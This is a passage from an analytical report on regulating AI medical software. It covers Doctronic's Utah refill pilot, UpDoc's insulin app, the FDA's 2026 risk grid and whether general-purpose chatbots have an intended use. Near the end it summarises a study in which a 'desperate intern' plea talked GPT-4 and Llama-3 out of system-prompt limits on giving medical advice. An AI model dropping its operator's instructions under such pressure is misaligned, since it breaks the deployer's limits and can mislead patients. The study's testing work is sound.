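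In practice, the software hasn't yet been autonomous in the IMDRF's sense. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said in April that, in the pilot's first phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The pilot is still in that phase, according to the department's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors are in the loop while "the AI is still doing all the work."

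If the state ends this review, the software would become conditionally autonomous, because it would still escalate some requests to a physician. Its code could stay the same, and so could its place in the IMDRF matrix. Renewing a drug is treatment, so for a serious condition the software falls in category III whether or not a doctor approves each renewal.

In the first five months of results, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. Out of every 100 requests, then, physicians disagreed with about 6 recommended renewals, which would presumably have gone to a pharmacy without the review.

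A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the renewal would have hurt the patient. Doctronic rated the reported disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and the Utah Department of Commerce has received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic and the sample is small. The state has started an independent review. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found possible vulnerabilities, though the state believes the safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users.

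*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes a plan for physicians to review the software's output for the first 250 patients. That is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the software made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 cases, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 (0.999 to the power of 250).

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately and complained that officials had gone ahead without consulting it. The board worried that patients could stay on outdated or poorly chosen drugs for months or years if nobody assessed them. The American College of Physicians also objects to letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice a side effect or a worsening condition. The agreement rate can't settle this objection,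 because it measures only whether the physician would have renewed the drug, not what else a physician might have found by examining or questioning the patient.

### UpDoc's insulin instructions

UpDoc adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281. A clinician first chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then types or talks to the app to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The software applies the clinician's rules and gives the patient the amount of the next dose.

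The clinician approves the app's dosing rules in advance and doesn't have to approve each dose. By default, the app can't change the dose by more than 20% at a time. Four 20% increases in a row would still bring the dose to slightly more than double, unless the clinician's maximum prevented it. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

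"Supervised" is probably the closest of the IMDRF's four degrees of autonomy, since the clinician can follow the patient's data and change the plan. The lock adds an element of conditional autonomy. If the patient counts as the user, the software could be non-autonomous, because the patient decides whether to inject the dose.

The clearance documents contain no trial results showing how well this arrangement works. The company did no clinical testing for the submission and relied on tests of the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely. It argued that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator.

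### Whether UpDoc counts as generative AI

UpDoc (2026) announced on June 25, 2026, that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The Congressional Research Service had published its contrary view two weeks earlier, so the timing could explain that disagreement. But after the FDA published its discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device, which the timing cannot explain.

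The public record doesn't confirm that the product contains a language model. Neither the clearance documents nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions language models or generative AI. They describe a "Conversation Service," also called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate "Clinical Service." The FDA classified the product as a drug dose calculator. Under the FDA-authorized plan for future changes, any update must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

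Innolitics was unsure in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) whether UpDoc's announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, treats the announced product and the one cleared in December as the same, and explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm calculates the dose.

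If that is right, both sides can be correct, because the FDA may regard UpDoc's conversation feature as a way of entering data rather than as integral to the product. That would be a narrow reading, because an error in the conversation can still change the dose. If a patient reports a glucose level of 80 and the model records 180, the algorithm will apply the clinician's rules to the wrong number. Innolitics also sees the main danger as the model extracting or passing on the wrong facts.

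The FDA's method of counting may also add to the confusion. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency compiles its public list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in authorization summaries and device classifications. A product whose summary never mentions a language model is easy to miss. The FDA plans to explore ways to tag devices that contain such models and encourages makers to disclose them in their public summaries.

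## The FDA's 2026 grid for generative AI

In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA proposed its own grid for judging the risk of generative AI in medical devices. One axis is the activity a software function performs, from supplying information to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The agency asked the public to answer the paper's 26 questions by October 19 under docket FDA-2026-N-7874.

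The grid has no legal force. The FDA states on its web page that the paper isn't meant to communicate expectations, even proposed ones, about the evidence in future submissions. A company can't rely on a low position on the grid to justify lighter testing.

The agency places each function on the grid, so one product can have more than one position. An app that explains blood test results and adjusts a drug dose would presumably have two.

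### The two axes

The activity axis starts with non-directive information. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a score for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event. The next level is action-directing information, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care. In both cases, a person still has to act. After that, the software takes the action itself, first under a health care professional's supervision and finally with full autonomy.

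Innolitics redrew the grid with the FDA's examples. On the consequences axis, which runs from limited to severe, advice about hydrocortisone, a mild steroid cream, for a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice about whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting insulin that keeps blood glucose steady between meals and overnight. The software only supplies information in these cases, but a patient who follows bad advice about chest pain or insulin could die.

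The same difference appears among functions that act alone. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient. An unsuitable antibiotic usually does limited harm, while a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by bleeding.

### The same examples in the 2014 matrix

The FDA's examples can also be classified using the IMDRF matrix. The categories below follow the definitions in N12, but an assessor would need each maker's full definition statement to confirm them.

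| Example | Position on the FDA grid | Likely IMDRF category |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk score | Non-directive information | II |
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information, low risk | I |
| Emergency care for chest pain | Action-directing information, high risk | III |
| Adjusting basal insulin | Information, high risk | II, or III for unsupported laypeople |
| Antibiotics for confirmed strep | Autonomous action, lesser consequences | II or III |
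| Clot-dissolving drug for stroke | Autonomous action, greater consequences | IV |

N12 and the FDA's grid mostly agree about which examples are dangerous, but they classify the risk score differently. N12 counts predicting a patient's risk of disease as driving clinical management, its middle level of significance. The FDA puts the score at the bottom of its activity axis because the score doesn't include a recommendation for action.

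The IMDRF categories and the FDA's grid also differ on whether a doctor's involvement affects classification. Stroke software and Doctronic's prescription renewals would keep their IMDRF categories if doctors stopped approving the outputs, but both would move further along the FDA's activity axis.

The FDA assigns no numbered tiers. Risk rises from the lower left corner of the grid to the upper right, so one function ranks above another if it is higher on at least one axis and no lower on the other. Advice on basal insulin and autonomous prescribing for strep can't be ranked this way, because the advice could do more harm but the prescribing involves less human control. If an assessor divided the consequences axis into limited, moderate and severe, the grid would have 12 cells, and 18 of the 66 possible pairs of cells couldn't be ranked for the same reason.

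The IMDRF settles all such cases in its table by treating the two scales as interchangeable. The FDA avoids this, but a regulator deciding which of two products needs a clinical trial will still need some way to weigh one axis against the other.

### Whether one axis can carry both directiveness and autonomy

The activity axis combines autonomy with directiveness, meaning how strongly an output points its user to one particular action.

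It makes some sense to combine them on one axis, because they mostly vary in different products. Directiveness matters while a person still has to act. Once the software acts by itself, it has nobody to direct, and products differ instead in whether anyone can stop them. The axis is therefore in effect two scales joined end to end. People do less at each stage: they interpret the information, then only decide whether to follow an instruction, then only watch for mistakes, and finally do nothing.

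Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid's axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. On this reading, the activity axis stands for probability, because oversight decreases as software approaches full autonomy and a wrong output becomes more likely to do harm. The probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(harm, given a wrong output)

The activity axis can represent only the second part. Like the matrix, it doesn't reflect how often the output is wrong, which the maker has to find out by testing.

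The axis is least convincing where the two scales join. Its order implies that, if the consequences are the same, telling a person what to do is less risky than acting under a professional's supervision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that patients at home follow 90 of every 100 dangerous instructions from an app, while a clinician supervising an ordering system lets through 40 of every 100 dangerous orders. More errors would then take effect through the app, although it is lower on the axis. This could plausibly happen, because a frightened patient with no medical training may be a weaker check than an attentive nurse.

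Non-directive information can also determine care. If a clinic prescribes a statin to everyone whose risk score exceeds a threshold, the score determines who gets the drug, even though it isn't a directive. In the IMDRF's diabetes example, a clinician reviews only the patients the program flags, so a single position on the axis can't describe what the program does for both flagged and unflagged patients.

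UpDoc's insulin app falls right at the join, because it gives the patient action-directing information while working under a clinician's supervision.

The FDA's wording clears up one ambiguity in the IMDRF's degrees of autonomy, which depend on who counts as the user. In the FDA's version, the supervisor has to be a health care professional, so a patient watching over an app doesn't qualify. But "supervised" could still mean either that the software waits for a professional's approval or that it goes ahead unless the professional objects. If the professional is busy, the difference could decide whether a mistake reaches the patient.

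Law firms already describe the axes differently. Arnold & Porter calls them independence of activity and severity of harm. Katten calls them "clinical significance and autonomy level," which is confusing to anyone who knows the 2014 matrix, where significance is separate from severity. Neither description mentions directiveness, so a maker relying on either might assume an app that gives firm instructions ranks low because it never acts.

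### Wording and disclaimers

According to Hall Render, the FDA thinks directiveness may be a continuum. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on an action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend," "should" and "consider." For example, a chatbot that replies, "Your symptoms are typical of a heart attack, and the nearest emergency department is five minutes away," hasn't explicitly recommended anything, but most people would understand that they should go there.

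The FDA also notes that adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an action-directing output less directive. If an app tells a patient to double tonight's insulin and then suggests talking to a doctor, the patient will probably inject the dose before the doctor's office opens.

If the FDA looked at what users can take from a product's output, the maker's description would count for less, and makers would find it harder to lower their risk rating through careful phrasing. The IMDRF's two skin cancer products are in different categories largely because of how their makers describe the output.

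Judging substance is also harder than checking for forbidden words. Two assessors can agree that "see a doctor today" is more directive than "these symptoms have many causes" but disagree about where either sentence belongs on the axis.

### Who is using the software

The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for health care professionals, because patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. It raises a similar question about generalists, since a dermatologist may notice that a program has misjudged a mole when a family doctor would not. Arnold & Porter points out that this concern resembles the independent-review condition in the legal exclusion for software that advises clinicians.

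Innolitics understands the FDA to mean that a patient-facing function may move up the consequences axis. That is an odd place for the adjustment, because a patient's lack of training makes a mistake more likely to go unnoticed but doesn't make a missed heart attack any more deadly. On Lenz's reading, the chance that nobody notices the mistake belongs with probability. The IMDRF's 2014 lay-user rule also raises the severity. Adjusting either severity or probability raises the overall risk, but an assessor who adjusts both would count the patient's lack of training twice.

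For some functions, expertise doesn't help users much in catching errors. Hall Render reports that the FDA singles out measurement, signal processing and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). A cardiologist may not be able to tell from a heart-rate figure alone that it is wrong. The figure is entirely non-directive, but the cardiologist may still accept it without question because there is nothing to check it against.

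### Conversations that become more directive

A chatbot conversation can move along the activity axis. A user might start by asking what ibuprofen does and end by asking how many tablets to take tonight for a bad back. Innolitics reports that the FDA would assess such systems on how conversations realistically develop, so a maker couldn't rely on the opening exchange to show that a product only informs.

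A small chance of drift in each reply adds up over a conversation. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of turning into an instruction, a conversation of 20 replies would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). In a real conversation, the chance probably rises as the user shares more details and presses for an answer. A maker who tests only single replies could therefore miss most of the problem.

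It isn't obvious which point in a conversation should determine a chatbot's position on the grid. Using the most directive possible reply would push nearly every open-ended chatbot toward the action-directing end, while an average would hide the one reply that matters. The emphasis on realistic trajectories suggests something in between, which requires estimating what real users will ask.

Agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software, raise a similar difficulty. An agent might look up a patient's record, calculate a dose and send an order, and each step could fall in a different place on the grid. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't propose a separate framework for agents but does ask whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

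### Escalating too little or too much

Software that decides whether a person needs more urgent care may delay treatment if it escalates too little. The FDA also sees risks in escalating too much, including unnecessary care, wasted resources, anxiety and, over time, a loss of trust. People who have made several pointless trips to the hospital may ignore the next warning.

Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain use an app and 50 of them are having an emergency. An app that sends everyone to the hospital misses no emergencies and causes 950 unnecessary visits. An app that detects 90% of the emergencies and correctly reassures 80% of the other users misses 5 emergencies and causes 190 unnecessary visits. Which app is better depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with an unnecessary visit, and on how crowded the hospital is.

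This app can be wrong by escalating too rarely or too often, and the consequences axis can't easily express both because it has only one value for relying on a wrong output. Escalating too rarely is the worse mistake, so it would presumably set the app's position, near the severe end. A maker who focused only on that mistake could make the app look safer by having it escalate more often. Counting over-escalation as a harm discourages this, but the maker still has to measure both error rates because the position on the grid doesn't show either.

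### Responses to the proposal

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper received more than 500 comments, with varied advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, supports using two axes. Its main objection is that companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on them. The Chamber agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make an instruction less directive, but makers can learn from this only what doesn't work. It wants objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine, and argues that without them companies may describe similar devices differently.

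The objection is strong. Limbic, for example, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, and licensed clinicians supervise every patient. Innolitics would place the agent at supervised action with limited consequences, because the company excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, among others. Innolitics thinks the consequences might be moderate without these exclusions. Another assessor could reasonably choose a higher level even with the exclusions, since a patient can become suicidal after treatment starts.

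The Chamber also worries that if a small difference in how a maker describes a device led to a much heavier burden, companies would design products to stay just below the line instead of making them safer. It wants requirements to rise in proportion to risk. The worry is fair for any system of tiers, as the jump from Class I to Class IIa in Europe shows. But the FDA's grid has no such lines yet, and the objective criteria the Chamber requests could create some. The two requests are compatible only if the criteria make a device's position on the grid clear and the evidence required increases gradually from one position to the next.

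The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA shouldn't presume a tool is riskier just because its user is a patient. In its example, a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The comparison is convincing because a clinician will normally see the gathered information before anyone changes the treatment. Still, some patients will act on what they read before the appointment, and the maker can't easily prevent it. The FDA has only asked whether patient-facing functions may be riskier, so the disagreement is mostly about what reviewers should assume until a maker provides evidence.

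The Chamber also wants the consequences axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output. The activity axis already accounts for professional supervision, so a maker could get credit for the same reviewer on both axes.

The AMA calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which fits the grid's basic idea. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups more generally want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices. These groups argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. A doctor sees one output at a time, while the maker can test thousands and knows how the product works. A maker can lower a product's position on the grid by adding a supervising clinician. If responsibility for mistakes also moves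 to that clinician, the clinician takes the blame for errors that may be hard to notice, while the maker benefits from the lower risk rating. The obvious counterargument is that hospitals choose which tools to buy and how to use them, so they can't leave everything to the developer.

Device makers disagree about how much they need new rules. Elad Walach, head of the imaging company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the discussion paper and warned that without FDA leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules, or a backlash after bad actors caused harm. These comments followed two years of debate. In early 2025, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative products, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated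 pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed's position is partly persuasive, because the grid's basic principle of applying more scrutiny to more dangerous uses is decades old. It is less persuasive for open-ended conversations, which older device software didn't have.

Some patient advocates are more concerned about products the grid doesn't cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those that companies don't market for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Bad advice about chest pain does the same damage whether or not it comes from a regulated device. But the FDA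 has authority only over products that meet the legal definition of a device, so a better grid wouldn't bring these chatbots under the agency's control.

### What the FDA left open

In the paper, the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions count as medical devices. Covington calls this a threshold issue of critical importance to many developers. Covington also finds no indication in the paper of how much testing or monitoring each region of the grid would require.

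The grid's relationship to regulatory classes I, II and III is also unclear. Existing practice doesn't fit well with the simplest mapping, which would put the lower left corner in Class I and the upper right in Class III. Advice on basal insulin sits high on the grid, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app through the 510(k) route. That route depends on whether a predicate exists, which the grid doesn't take into account.

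The Chamber opposes any automatic link between a product's position on the grid and its class or review route. In its view, those depend on the statute and on whether a comparable device exists. It would use the grid to decide how much evidence a maker needs and how to manage the risks. That would let the FDA try out the grid without rewriting the classes. The drawback is that each product would have two risk ratings, and a company with a product in a moderate class could face the evidence requirements of a much more dangerous one.

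The FDA also declined to say whether it has the legal authority to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for reviewing products before sale appear to fit within existing processes, but the FDA may need new powers to carry out some of the ideas for monitoring them afterward.

Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years after that. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. For example, it accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorized them. The first few generative devices it authorizes may similarly show what a position on the grid means in practice before it publishes formal policy.

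## Intended use, and why general-purpose models lack one

The IMDRF matrix and the FDA's grid can grade a product only once someone has said what it is for. The maker of a general-purpose assistant usually hasn't. The argument that the matrix can't handle such a product has four steps:

1. An assessor works out the category from the maker's definition statement.
2. The statement fixes the product's medical purpose, its users and the patients' condition.
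3. The maker of a general-purpose model states no medical purpose, or disclaims one.
4. The model therefore has no category. If the assessor instead counts every use the maker could foresee, the model lands in category IV, because a single use at that level is enough.

Neither outcome helps a regulator decide how much scrutiny the model needs. The matrix gives no guidance for a model without a category, and category IV would put the model and every competing chatbot, however carefully built, alongside software that diagnoses strokes.

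### One chatbot, three requests

Suppose a woman with no medical training asks the same chatbot three questions over a month. She wants to know what a slightly low iron result on her blood test means. Later she has a sudden, severe headache and asks whether she can sleep it off. She also takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks whether to change her dose after missing two tablets. Under the definitions in the IMDRF's N12, the answers would probably fall into these categories:

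| Request | Significance | Severity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a slightly low iron result | Inform | Non-serious | I |
| Judge a sudden, severe headache | Drive | Critical | III |
| Change a warfarin dose | Drive | Critical | III |

The blood test would move up to category II (1 + 3 − 2) if the result pointed to something like kidney disease, because that condition is at least serious and the lay-user rule would make the situation critical.

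Most headaches are harmless, but a sudden, severe one can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Telling the woman whether to seek care is triage, which N12 counts as driving clinical management. If the chatbot tells her she has a migraine, it has made a diagnosis, which falls in category IV.

Too much warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little lets clots form. The closest example in N12 is the insulin calculator, which is in category II. The lay-user rule raises the warfarin answer to category III. A strict assessor might count "take an extra tablet tonight" as treatment rather than an aid to treatment, which would put the answer in category IV.

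A product whose definition statement listed these three uses would be in category III, or in IV on the stricter readings. If every foreseeable use counted, it would be in IV, because someone will eventually ask whether a parent's slurred speech is a stroke. It would stay in IV even if it also answered a million harmless questions about vitamins.

The maker can't easily avoid this problem by dividing the product into modules. Under N12, each module can keep its own category, but here the same model produces all three answers, so there is no separate piece of code to classify. The FDA's grid is more promising because it places each function separately, but a chatbot's functions would have to be types of question, and someone would have to list them.

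### How well the steps hold up

The first step describes N12 correctly, but the IMDRF also requires the definition statement to be accurate and complete, so a maker that leaves it blank does not qualify for category I. "No category" means nobody has assessed the product, but it is easy to mistake for a low category.

A maker could satisfy the second step in form only, by writing that its chatbot "helps adults understand their health." This identifies the users, but significance and severity would still depend on what each user asks. The sentence is too vague to be the "clear and strong statement about intended use" that the IMDRF wants.

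The fourth step needs an assumption that isn't in N12. The highest-category rule covers the uses in the definition statement, not every use the maker could foresee. A foreseeable use counts only if the maker writes it down or a regulator concludes that the maker intended it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, and on whether a maker can avoid having a medical purpose by not stating one.

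### How American officials infer intent

Section 801.4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets officials infer intent from a company's words, a product's design or the circumstances of its distribution (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). The FDA added the words "design or composition" in 2021, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2021).

One relevant circumstance is that a company knows customers use its product for something it neither labels nor advertises. But the FDA won't treat a company as intending a new use solely because it knows that health care providers use its device that way. This exception applies only if the device already has FDA authorization or is exempt from premarket notification. A company that offers an unreviewed chatbot to the public meets neither condition.

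Under the rule, such knowledge may show intent, but it doesn't necessarily make a chatbot a device on its own. Officials can weigh it along with the other evidence, and a court could weigh it differently.

Intended use can also change as a product passes from one company to another. A seller that intends the product for uses its supplier did not intend has to provide adequate labeling for them. If a start-up sold access to a general-purpose model as a warfarin adviser, the start-up's product would have a medical purpose even if the model's developer never intended one.

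### OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health conversations within its chatbot, on January 7, 2026. Anthropic followed four days later with Claude for Healthcare, which also lets users connect their medical records, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

OpenAI's announcement *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) includes the disclaimer "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." On the same page, OpenAI promotes the product as a way to understand recent test results, prepare for a doctor's appointment and get advice on diet and exercise. One of its sample questions is "How's my cholesterol trending?"

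OpenAI also knows how people use ChatGPT, and estimates that more than 230 million of them ask it health and wellness questions every week. Over two years, more than 260 physicians gave feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI writes that this work shaped, among other things, "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician." That is a sensible safety measure, but judging how urgently someone needs a clinician is also triage, so the work is evidence that OpenAI designed the product for a medical function.

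Quincy Martin and Alex Peile go further in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard. They argue that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device despite the disclaimer. They reason that if it has no guardrails to stop people from seeking medical advice, that absence is an intentional design feature.

This argument would also apply to a medical encyclopedia, which doesn't stop its readers from diagnosing themselves either. OpenAI's decisions to connect its product to people's medical records and train it on escalation are better evidence of intended use, because they were deliberate.

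A regulator could use that evidence to infer some medical uses but not all. Explaining test results to unsupported laypeople would put ChatGPT Health in category I or II, and advising them how urgently to see a doctor could put it in category III. So a regulator doesn't have to choose between no category and category IV. But this approach leaves out uses that a maker neither promotes nor blocks, which may include changing a warfarin dose.

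### The wellness exemption

The FDA's *General Wellness* guidance, updated in January 2026, covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Congress had already excluded software for healthy habits unrelated to any disease from the legal definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the FDA also uses enforcement discretion for low-risk software that links healthy habits to a lower risk or impact of certain chronic diseases.

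Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that, under the update, the FDA may also treat noninvasive estimates of blood pressure or blood glucose as wellness features when they are "intended solely for wellness uses." The same reading can therefore be a wellness feature or a medical measurement, depending on how the company intends people to use it.

Advice about iron-rich food might qualify as wellness. The headache and warfarin requests clearly don't. Explaining an abnormal test result is a doubtful case because the result may indicate a disease.

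Companies with narrow products can stay within the policy if they are careful. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give personalized wellness recommendations. The company said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first. The National Law Review advises wellness companies to review marketing, notifications and in-app text together, since all of it can affect the intended use. A chatbot's in-app text includes every reply, which nobody can review in advance.

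### Claims and functions in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer says in the label, the instructions, promotional and sales material, and the clinical evaluation. A disclaimer on the label therefore can't cancel a medical claim in an advertisement. Unlike the American rule, the definition doesn't mention the product's design or the company's knowledge of how people use it.

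According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a tool is a medical device if its maker makes a specific medical claim and its algorithm gives disease-related advice relevant to diagnosis or therapy. By this standard, chatbots whose makers claim they give patients medical advice are probably on the EU market illegally. If a language model has no clear medical purpose, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear how the regulation applies, in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*.

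Some researchers would give more weight to what a product does. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue for treating chatbots that provide therapy-like functions as medical devices. That would stop companies from avoiding the rules by staying silent about intended use, but it would stretch a definition of medical device that depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for.

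### The AI Airlock workshop

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, held a workshop on this problem on February 5, 2026. It was part of the AI Airlock, the agency's program for testing regulatory approaches with real AI products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarizes the discussion and states that it isn't agency policy.

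The participants came from the MHRA, the National Health Service, the health technology assessor NICE, industry, universities and patient groups, among others. The MHRA calls the event a simulation, but it was a roundtable discussion, not a software test. The delegates tried to find wording that separates medical from non-medical AI, and signs that a product is outgrowing its stated purpose. They had two products based on language models to work with:

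- TORTUS turns recordings of consultations into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device. The delegates had to decide when documentation becomes decision support.
- Nu is a health coach from the company Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool. Numan planned to add personalized explanations of blood test results, and the delegates had to decide whether that would make it a device.

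The delegates thought the use of a person's own medical data was a key factor for Nu. Nu would approach the boundary if it interpreted someone's blood results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or if Numan claimed that it could. General information about iron would therefore not cross the boundary, but an explanation of the woman's own result, the kind of answer ChatGPT Health is built to give, would come close to it or cross it.

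The delegates found that words such as "diagnose," "screen" and "prescribe" in a product description tend to imply a medical purpose, but that context can change the meaning of almost anything. For example, advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but delegates felt it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

The delegates also thought that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a device, while "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. This distinction seems to conflict with the MHRA's account of the existing rules, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis if the users are laypeople. It also fits poorly with the delegates' view that a product's actual function and risks should determine whether it is a device, because someone with a severe headache may react to "you may have a brain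 bleed" exactly as they would to "you have a brain bleed".

Delegates considered simple disclaimers insufficient and wanted technical guardrails, such as limiting replies to predefined uses or disabling diagnostic answers. But they recognized that a company that restricts its product may lose users to general-purpose chatbots without such limits. They therefore proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would require a working definition of medical advice, which the delegates had not fully agreed on after a day of discussion.

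A more modest idea was a "Disqualification Statement," in which a company explains why its product isn't a medical device and how it prevents the product from becoming one. The MHRA couldn't enforce these statements, because it has no authority over products that aren't devices, but they would give outsiders specific claims to check.

### Telling a model not to act like a device

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from producing output like that of a medical device. The prompt described each model as a decision support tool that was used in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorization. The model could offer information to support a health professional, but it mustn't replace or direct the professional's judgment, especially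 in an emergency.

The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each one, they first asked for advice on preventive care and then described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they tried to talk the model out of its instructions by posing as a desperate intern. They ran every scenario five times, so each percentage below is based on 25 answers.

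| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 36% |

The figures show how often the final answer contained device-like advice, meaning a specific diagnosis or treatment. Llama-3 started to give such advice in 4 of its preventive care answers, but the text was then replaced with an apology, apparently by a separate filter. That filter evidently let many of the emergency answers through.

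The researchers then added 48 examples of device and non-device advice from FDA guidance to the prompt and repeated the test. The overall rates in emergencies didn't change. With the intern's plea, GPT-4's rate fell to 68% and Llama-3's rose to 76%.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is surprising because the Llama-3 recommendations they selected include aspirin for a stroke and for an opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and it doesn't treat an overdose.

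The study also found that some device-like advice is appropriate for any bystander, such as advice to give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld that advice. The study measured only whether models crossed the regulatory line, which is a different failure from giving a dangerous answer.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two models and a few ways of prompting, and that the guidance they used isn't binding. The FDA has since revised that guidance. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* describes the January 2026 version as softer, so some of the answers might no longer count as device-like. Both models are long out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current ones.

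A study reported by eMarketer found medical disclaimers in 26% of AI outputs in 2022 but only 1% in 2025, which suggests that developers have become less cautious. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the decline may overstate the change in caution. Still, a company that relies on disclaimers to show its intent may find few of them in its product's answers.

### Regulating only narrow products

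The FDA currently answers the argument by classifying the product built with a general-purpose model rather than the model itself. AdvaMed, the industry group that considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient, also favors focusing on intended use rather than particular technologies, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*.

This works when a company declares a medical purpose, as UpDoc did for its insulin app. The third step of the argument is then false, and an assessor can classify the product normally. It doesn't work when the general assistant is itself the finished product. If the woman asks ChatGPT about warfarin, no downstream company has stated a narrower intended use.

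It also penalizes companies for being specific. A start-up that offers a warfarin adviser has to collect evidence and submit it for review, while the developer of a general assistant that can answer the same questions does not. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," for example by handling administrative work.

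### Restricting the model to a declared scope

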